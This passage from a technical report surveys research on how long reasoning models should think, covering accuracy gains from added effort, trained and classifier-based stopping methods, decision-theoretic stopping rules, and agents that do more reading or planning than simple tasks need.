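Ghosal and colleagues confirmed that one model's answers became more varied as they added more "Waits", and they consider the early gains an illusion. This added variety explains the later decline in accuracy better than the early gains, since guessing more widely rarely finds the right number in a mathematics problem. The researchers also found that, with 16,000 tokens in total, generating several separate traces and taking the most common answer was up to 22% more accurate than extending a single trace.

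The models in these experiments were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and had been trained to imitate the reasoning of the larger DeepSeek R1. The experiments also made them keep reasoning long after they would have stopped. The decline is therefore weak evidence about how a current leading model behaves when it stops on its own.

### What more thinking does for newer models

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models released since July 2026 on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture or following a simple rule about letters. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The paper measured how often a model would get all four right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in all. A model that got each answer right 97% of the time, independently, would do this for only 61% of groups. The five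 best models did it for 86% on average, because their mistakes tended to fall on the same questions.

Raising reasoning effort from low to the highest setting increased this score for 16 of the 18 models. The other two models' scores fell by about one point, which is within the margin of error. The table shows how the effect differed between kinds of question.

| Model | All questions, low → highest effort | Mathematics and symbols | Vision |
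|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 74.3% → 92.4% | 57.2% → 98.3% | 83.7% → 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 63.1% → 80.5% | 55.1% → 97.5% | 66.8% → 69.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 35.3% → 67.6% | 43.9% → 85.3% | 35.9% → 55.7% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 70.2% → 68.9% | 85.5% → 93.3% | 62.1% → 47.9% |

At both settings, nearly every model got at least one of the 16 answers right in almost every group. Extra thinking therefore made the models more reliable in cases where they could already find a right answer. It raised the models' average score by 30 points in logical deduction but by only 2 in counting objects. Gemini 4 Hydrogen's drop on vision questions is large, but it is based on only 51 groups. Visual mistakes made up 73% of all wrong answers. If a model has misread a picture, reasoning from that misreading won't correct it.

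Most of the benefit can come from a little thinking. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% with no reasoning, 36.6% at low effort and 44.7% at high effort. Gemini 4 Neon used about 790 tokens per question at low effort and 9,850 at its highest setting, but scored no higher. GPT-6.2 Astra had the best score and used about 200 tokens per question. *The Deterministic Horizon* cites another finding that fits these results, that the best length of reasoning gets shorter as models become more capable.

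Newer models still make some of the mistakes that Gema and colleagues described. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle without noticing what had changed, or accepted a false premise. Smaller models sometimes worked out the correct result and then wrote a different final answer.

Thinking longer can also help a lot on harder problems, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol on Realtime-Bench when the clock was paused. On AIME, reasoning more than doubled the accuracy of both older text models.

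Thinking can also make a model attempt more questions, which increases both right and wrong answers. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) compared models with their thinking mode on and off. On FRAMES, whose questions require combining several facts, thinking raised GPT-5's right answers from 14.6% to 64.9% and its wrong answers from 10.4% to 15.4%. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, thinking raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's right answers by 9.8 percentage points and its wrong answers by 19. Thinking therefore made Gemini's results on SimpleQA worse overall if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

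### Predictable changes of belief

Many decisions depend on a probability instead of a single right answer. The reflection principle implies that a reasoner shouldn't be able to predict which way its own credence will move. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether the credences that language models express follow this rule. They had GPT-4o read other models' reasoning, as well as its own, and estimate the credence expressed at each stage. They then fitted a straight line to the changes:

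$$\Delta b = \beta_0 + M\,b_{\text{prior}} + \varepsilon.$$

Here b<sub>prior</sub> is the starting credence, Δb is the change, and ε is the part of the change that the line doesn't explain. If changes are unpredictable, M should be zero. If M is 0.1, a credence that starts at 80% rises on average by 5 percentage points more than one that starts at 30%.

M was positive in 51 of 54 tests of ordinary step-by-step reasoning. It averaged 0.04 on forecasting questions, 0.09 on whether a conference would accept a scientific paper, and 0.10 on questions about values. These figures are for a single step of reasoning, so the effect can build up over a long trace. Telling the models to think critically barely reduced M. In forecasting, models whose M was further from zero made less accurate predictions, so the extra confidence doesn't seem justified.

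Random errors in GPT-4o's estimates of the starting credence can't explain the result, because they would push M down. If an estimate is too high by chance, the next one will usually be lower. But the models may state their view cautiously at first and more firmly later, so a model that is 80% confident throughout could seem to become more confident as it reasons. Only one of the six models, DeepSeek R1, had special training in long reasoning, and all six are now well behind the leading models.

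If a model had information about such a drift, it could correct for it by moving its final credence back towards its initial one. M provides an estimate of how far to move it, which a general doubt about the model's updating would not.

### Reasoning when the agent should look

An agent that can act also risks trying to answer by thought alone questions that only observation can settle. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this in 19 models, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, that were trying to fix real software faults. The models could run the program at any time to see what happened. Some kept making elaborate plans without carrying them out. Others issued several commands without waiting to see whether the first had worked, or gave up because they predicted failure.

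Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored each attempt from 0 to 10 according to how much the agent relied on its own predictions instead of checking. Models trained to reason averaged 3.5, compared with 2.2 for other models. Among the reasoning models, the share of faults fixed was about 8 percentage points lower for each extra point on this scale. That doesn't prove the habit caused the failures, since smaller models had higher scores and may have been worse at programming anyway.

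In this study, "overthinking" doesn't mean using more tokens. At high reasoning effort, o1 scored slightly lower on overthinking than at low effort (2.4 compared with 2.8), and it fixed 29.1% of the faults instead of 21.0%. Longer reasoning may have helped it recognise when it needed to run the program. The whole test cost $1,400 at high effort and $400 at low effort. Running o1 twice at low effort and keeping the attempt with the lower overthinking score fixed 27.3% of the faults for $800.

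Changing how the agent issued commands made a bigger difference. When o1 used a built-in format for calling tools, instead of writing its commands as ordinary text, its overthinking score fell from 2.4 to 1.1 and it fixed 47.7% of the faults. Cuadron and colleagues doubt that the format alone explains all of the improvement, because on another test of tool use the format raised o1's score only from 36% to 41%.

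## How do language models decide when to stop thinking?

A language model writes its reasoning one token at a time. It gives a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. One of these tokens marks the end of the reasoning, and once the software picks it, the model begins its final answer. Most models have no separate part that weighs more thinking against stopping, so when they stop depends on the probability they learned in training to give this token after the text so far.

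### Effort levels and token limits

The companies behind the leading models let programmers influence when a model stops thinking through an effort setting. Anthropic's *Effort*, a guide for programmers using its Claude models, lists five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. The default is high for Claude Fable 5.2 and medium for Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI offers the same five levels for GPT-6.1 Sol, with medium as the default.

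According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the model determines how much to think on each request. Anthropic calls the effort level "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At low effort, Claude still thinks about a hard problem, but less than at high effort. Programmers can't turn thinking off for Fable 5.2 or Opus 5.5, and Anthropic rejects requests that set a token budget for these models' thinking. The hard limit covers the thinking and the answer together, so a programmer who sets it too low may get reasoning without an answer.

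This arrangement splits the decision between the programmer, who knows what a right answer is worth and how long the user can wait, and the model, which has the question. Anthropic advises programmers to find a good effort level by trying several on their own tasks, which amounts to measuring a rough performance profile. Fable 5.2 gets most of the benefit at high, and max often adds only a little to xhigh while taking longer and costing more. In long agent tasks at low effort, however, Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or a check, or to stop early.

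Programmers can change the level between messages on several Claude models. Within a message, the model still needs some way to tell when it has thought enough. Researchers have tried to improve this ability in much smaller models that anyone can download.

### Learning from finished traces

Once a trace is complete, it is easy to see where the model could have stopped without changing its answer. Brown, Fu and Russell (2026), in *Settle*, use this to train the end-of-reasoning token:

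1. The model works through a practice problem, and the researchers save the trace.
2. They cut the trace at up to 40 points, mostly at paragraph breaks, and make the model give a short answer from each.
3. They label a point "stop" if the answer there, and at every later point, matches the answer at the end of the trace. They label all the other points "continue".
4. They train the model to make the end-of-reasoning token more probable at the "stop" points and less probable at the "continue" points.

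If a<sub>k</sub> is the answer at point k, a<sub>T</sub> is the answer at the end, and E is 1 when two answers match and 0 when they don't, the label for point j is

$$y_j = \prod_{k=j}^{K} E(a_k, a_T).$$

A single later mismatch makes the product zero. In one trace about a pie chart, the model first gave the right angle, 107°, after 1,235 tokens, but then changed to 106° before going back to 107°. The "stop" labels begin at 1,573 tokens, because the answer stayed at 107° from that point on.

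The training also penalises changes to the model's other predictions. When Brown and colleagues removed this penalty, the model repeated the end-of-reasoning token or left out its answer, and its accuracy fell to 0.03%. With the penalty, training took about an hour on one processor, and the model needed no extra software afterwards. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters.

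| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 95.2% | 94.7% | 4,829 | 2,904 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 66.6% | 70.4% | 9,024 | 5,750 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 55.6% | 55.9% | 8,565 | 7,433 |
| AMC23 (competition mathematics) | 93.4% | 90.8% | 7,617 | 4,903 |
| Minerva (quantitative problems) | 48.2% | 44.5% | 6,536 | 3,327 |

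The model used fewer tokens on every test but lost 2 to 4 points of accuracy on two of them. The original model did much worse when simply limited to 4,096 tokens, scoring 87.7% on MATH-500 with an average of 3,115 tokens. Brown and colleagues also trained another version to imitate the same traces, cut off at the first stable answer. It scored 87.5%, while a version of Settle that used about as many tokens scored 93.6%.

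They also checked whether the end-of-reasoning token carried any useful information before the training. They compared pairs of points at the same length where the model currently had the right answer, one where it would keep the answer and one where it would later change it. The original model gave the token a higher probability at the lasting answer about half the time, which is no better than chance. After training, it did so about 70% of the time.

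*ESTAR* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate classifier to predict whether more reasoning would change the model's answer. While the model reasons, the classifier tracks which answer the model's token probabilities favour, how often that answer has changed, and whether confidence is still rising. From these it estimates the chance that stopping now would give the same answer as the full trace, and it ends the reasoning when the estimate reaches 90%. On medical exam questions, this cut Qwen3-8B's reasoning from 2,412 tokens to 549, and accuracy fell from 77.5% to 76.8%. On the AIME competition, it halved the reasoning, and accuracy fell from 70.0% to 66.7%, a difference of one question in thirty.

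Running the classifier at every token is impractical, so Wang and colleagues also trained the model to propose stopping points, which the classifier accepts or rejects. In a last stage of training, they rewarded the model for proposing to stop early at points where its answer was right. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, the complete system cut the average length over four tests from 4,799 tokens to 1,290, while accuracy fell from 74.9% to 74.2%. One of the tests, MATH-500, also supplied training examples, so the drop there from 3,962 tokens to 635 may not carry over to new problems. Without that test, the average still falls from about 5,080 tokens to 1,510.

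### Signals inside the model

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, argue that models already contain the information they need to stop, and that the usual way of picking tokens hides it. Their evidence comes from a search that develops several traces at once. At each step, the search extends every trace in several ways and keeps the ones with the highest average log-probability per token,

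$$\Phi = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p(y_i \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}),$$

where y<sub>i</sub> is the i-th token and k is the number of tokens so far. It finishes when one of these traces reaches the end-of-reasoning token.

On 100 problems from MATH-500, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 84% with ordinary sampling, and its responses averaged 3,419 tokens. With a search that kept four traces, it scored 92%, and the responses it returned averaged 2,609 tokens. When the search judged each trace only by its newest token, accuracy fell to 79%. The search still takes more computation than ordinary sampling, because it develops four traces instead of one.

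Huang and colleagues therefore used a version of the search only in training. The model made eight attempts at each practice problem, two with the search and six without, and the training reinforced the attempts that reached the right answer. After training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 94.4% to 95.0%, while its responses shrank from 5,640 tokens to 3,015. On AIME 2025, its accuracy fell from 67.3% to 66.6%, and its responses shrank from 18,342 tokens to 10,052. The same training without the search also shortened the responses, to 4,470 tokens on MATH-500 and 13,981 on AIME 2025, so the search accounts for roughly half of the reduction.

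The claim that models "implicitly know" when to stop seems to conflict with the coin-toss result from Brown and colleagues. But Huang and colleagues also found that a short, good trace can score highly as a whole even when the end-of-reasoning token that closes it has a fairly low probability. The useful signal may come from comparing whole traces, which a model writing only one trace can't do.

On paper, the method closest to decision theory is the one that Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) describe in *State of Thought Enables Endogenous Reasoning*. They define the value of being in state m at step t as

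$$V_t(m) = \max\{V_t^{\text{stop}}(m),\; V_t^{\text{cont}}(m)\},$$

where the value of continuing already has the cost of another step subtracted. This is the comparison that Hansen and Zilberstein's anytime algorithms make. The program that Gong and colleagues tested, however, never calculates either value. After each sentence, it takes four measurements from the model's internal activity: how spread out the sentence's representation is, how far it has moved since the previous sentence, whether it is still moving in the same direction, and how uncertain the model is about its next tokens. A formula with five adjustable numbers turns these into a probability of stopping. In training, the target was to stop once the reasoning was well advanced and confident, if the trace ended in a right answer. If it ended in a wrong one, the target was to stop only when the reasoning was late and had stalled.

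Gong and colleagues report 62.6% fewer tokens than the average of many other methods, but some of those methods write several answers to each question. Compared with ordinary step-by-step reasoning on one model, Llama-3.1-8B, their program cut the average from 213 tokens to 75 on general questions and from 272 to 256 on quantitative ones, but raised it from 198 to 263 on questions about long documents. The program also selects which earlier sentences the model can still see, so better stopping may explain only part of its gains in accuracy. Stopping seems to depend heavily on one of the four measurements, how far the representation has moved, because traces became four to five times as long when the researchers blanked it out.

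### A settled answer can be wrong

Settle's labels and ESTAR's classifier both target whether the model's answer will still be the same at the end, so they concern reversals rather than correctness. Suppose the right answer to a question is 12, and four traces give the following answers at four points.

| Answers along the trace | Where the answer becomes stable | Answer on stopping there | Was 12 available earlier? |
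|---|---|---|---|
| 15, 12, 12, 12 | Second point | 12 | No |
| 12, 15, 12, 12 | Third point | 12 | Yes |
| 15, 15, 15, 15 | First point | 15 | No |
| 12, 15, 15, 15 | Second point | 15 | Yes |

In every row, a perfect predictor of stability gives the same answer as the full trace, so it saves tokens without changing accuracy. It would stop at once with a wrong answer in the third trace, and in the fourth it would wait until the model had abandoned the right one. It can't recover right answers that models reach and then abandon, which Caldarella and colleagues put at 22% of questions for Qwen3 on GPQA. Settle's gain on OlympiadBench must have some other cause, perhaps that fewer attempts reached the 16,384-token limit.

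Brown and colleagues accept this, but point out that if the rest of the trace won't correct a wrong answer, the model may as well stop. They also tried making the labels from the known right answers. Only 689 of 40,000 labels changed, and the results were similar, so the choice of target hardly mattered on their practice problems. It would matter more on questions where a model often settles on a mistake, such as the easy picture questions that newer models misread in Kelly and colleagues' study.

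When a language model's answer is stable, meaning that more reasoning wouldn't change it, the model can stop thinking, but the answer may still be too unreliable to act on. Suppose a model advises the truck firm on the irreversible sale of its depot. The model settles on "sell" after 500 tokens and would give the same answer after 50,000, so more reasoning wouldn't help. But its settled answers to questions like this are right only 60% of the time. A stopping method trained on stability would end the reasoning at the right moment, but at 60%, as before, the firm does better to wait a week while its routing program settles the question than to sell now.

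Wang and colleagues give a theoretical condition for a safe stop that resembles Lewis's advice to deliberate until a credence is resilient. Let γ<sub>t</sub> be the probability of the leading answer minus that of the runner-up, if the model stopped at step t. Let TV<sub>t</sub> be the total amount by which the answer probabilities can be expected to move during the rest of the trace. The model should stop when

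$$\mathrm{TV}_t \leq c\,\gamma_t$$

for some small number c. The leading answer can't lose its place unless the probabilities move by at least γ<sub>t</sub> in total. By Markov's inequality, a standard result about averages, the chance of that is at most TV<sub>t</sub>/γ<sub>t</sub>, and so at most c. If the lead is 40 percentage points and the expected movement is 2 points, the leader will change at most 5% of the time.

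This would be a statistical guarantee, but only against reversals. It also requires knowing how much the probabilities will move on average, which nobody can determine from an unfinished trace. Wang and colleagues train their classifier because they can't apply the condition directly.

A developer who wants to limit the errors caused by early stopping needs questions with known answers. Suppose the developer tests a stopping method on 300 new questions drawn at random from the kind it will face, and early stopping never turns a right answer into a wrong one. The developer can then be 95% confident that this happens on fewer than 1% of such questions, because if the rate were 1% or more, the chance of seeing no such errors in 300 questions would be less than 5%. The limit no longer holds if users start asking different kinds of questions, and it doesn't cover questions the model would have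 got wrong anyway.

### What the answer is worth

The chance that an answer will change is only one part of the value of computation. Let q be the chance that finishing the trace would change the answer. In the cases where it changes, let r<sub>0</sub> be the chance that the present answer is right and r<sub>1</sub> the chance that the final one is. If a right answer is worth S more than a wrong one, and finishing costs c, the model should finish when

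$$q\,(r_1 - r_0)\,S > c.$$

Suppose changed answers are right 60% of the time (r<sub>1</sub>), the answers they replace were right 20% of the time (r<sub>0</sub>), and finishing costs 2 cents. ESTAR's classifier stops the model when the chance that finishing would change its answer, q, is 10%. Finishing is then worth 0.1 × 0.4 × S, where S is the value of a right answer, so it breaks even when S is 50 cents. The model should stop earlier for a question worth 10 cents, when the chance of keeping its answer reaches 50%, and later for one worth $100, when that chance reaches 99.95%. If r<sub>1</sub> is below r<sub>0</sub>, changes do more harm than good, and the model should stop even if tokens are free.

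None of the four methods adjusts its stopping rule in this way. The table shows what each one takes into account.

| Method | What the training favours | Cost of tokens | Stakes, deadline or irreversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Stopping once the answer matches every later one | A fixed weight, set before training | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Keeping the final answer, then early stops with a right answer | A fixed reward for stopping early | No |
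| Huang and colleagues | Right answers, some of them found by the search | No separate term | No |
| Gong and colleagues | Stopping when confident and well advanced, later if the answer is wrong | In the theory only | No |

A developer can still adjust how readily a model stops thinking. When Brown and colleagues raised the weight on stopping from 0.10 to 0.25, the average on MATH-500 fell from 2,904 tokens to 2,356 and accuracy fell from 94.7% to 93.7%. But changing the weight requires retraining the model, and the new weight applies to every question. The threshold in ESTAR is easier to change, and a programmer could set it higher for a question about a drug dose than for one about a film. Raising a commercial model's effort level is a cruder way to do the same thing.

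Token counts are also an imperfect measure of delay. Settle cut the typical wait for a single answer from 13.25 seconds to 7.66, but when the computer handled 32 problems at once, the total time fell by only about 7%. A model with a deadline would need to track elapsed time as well as the length of its text.

### Agents that do too much on simple tasks

An agent can also waste effort on reading files and running checks. Yin and Feng (2026), in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, start from a request to replace one icon on a web page with another that is already there. The agent re-read the icon library, browsed the site's folders and went over its structure again before changing two lines. They measure the cost of a task as

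$$C = T + 0.02\,N_{\text{tokens}} + 0.5\,N_{\text{calls}} + 1.5\,N_{\text{files}},$$

where T is the time in seconds and the other terms count tokens, tool calls and files read in full.

One study compared four simulated ways of working on 121 editing tasks. Every simulated agent can make an edit once it has seen the relevant text, so the agents differ only in what they look at.

| Way of working | Tasks completed | Average cost |
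|---|---|---|
| Read everything first | 100% | 122.9 |
| Search once, then edit | 66.9% | 17.2 |
| Search, then follow links to other files if needed | 100% | 22.1 |
| Estimate the task's size, try the smallest plan, expand if it fails | 100% | 18.6 |
| Cheapest sequence that works | 100% | 11.7 |

The agent that read everything was most wasteful on the simplest tasks, where it used about 23 times the resources it needed, compared with about 6 times on the hardest. Yin and Feng point out that this is partly because reading everything takes nearly the same resources whatever the task. They designed this agent to be over-cautious, so the figures don't show how much real agents waste. They also tested a real agent, based on the older model GPT-4o, on an open-source program. It too read more than it needed to, though by a smaller margin, and starting with the smallest plan was again the cheapest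 and fastest approach, with a similar success rate.

In the simulation, the agent's first estimate didn't have to be very accurate. When Yin and Feng reworded the instructions to remove the agent's usual clues, it underestimated a third of the tasks instead of 15%. It still completed all of them, and its average cost rose by only 9%, because it looked further when a check failed. When it couldn't expand its plan, it completed 85%. On the hardest tasks, the agent that followed links from the start did better, because underestimating added so much to the cost.

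This agent also takes some account of the stakes, giving low-risk edits a quick check and high-risk ones a heavier test. Unlike a stable answer, a passed test is evidence that the edit works. But the method relies on being able to try something, see it fail and try again. That is fine for an icon on a web page, but an agent sending a payment has to check before it acts.
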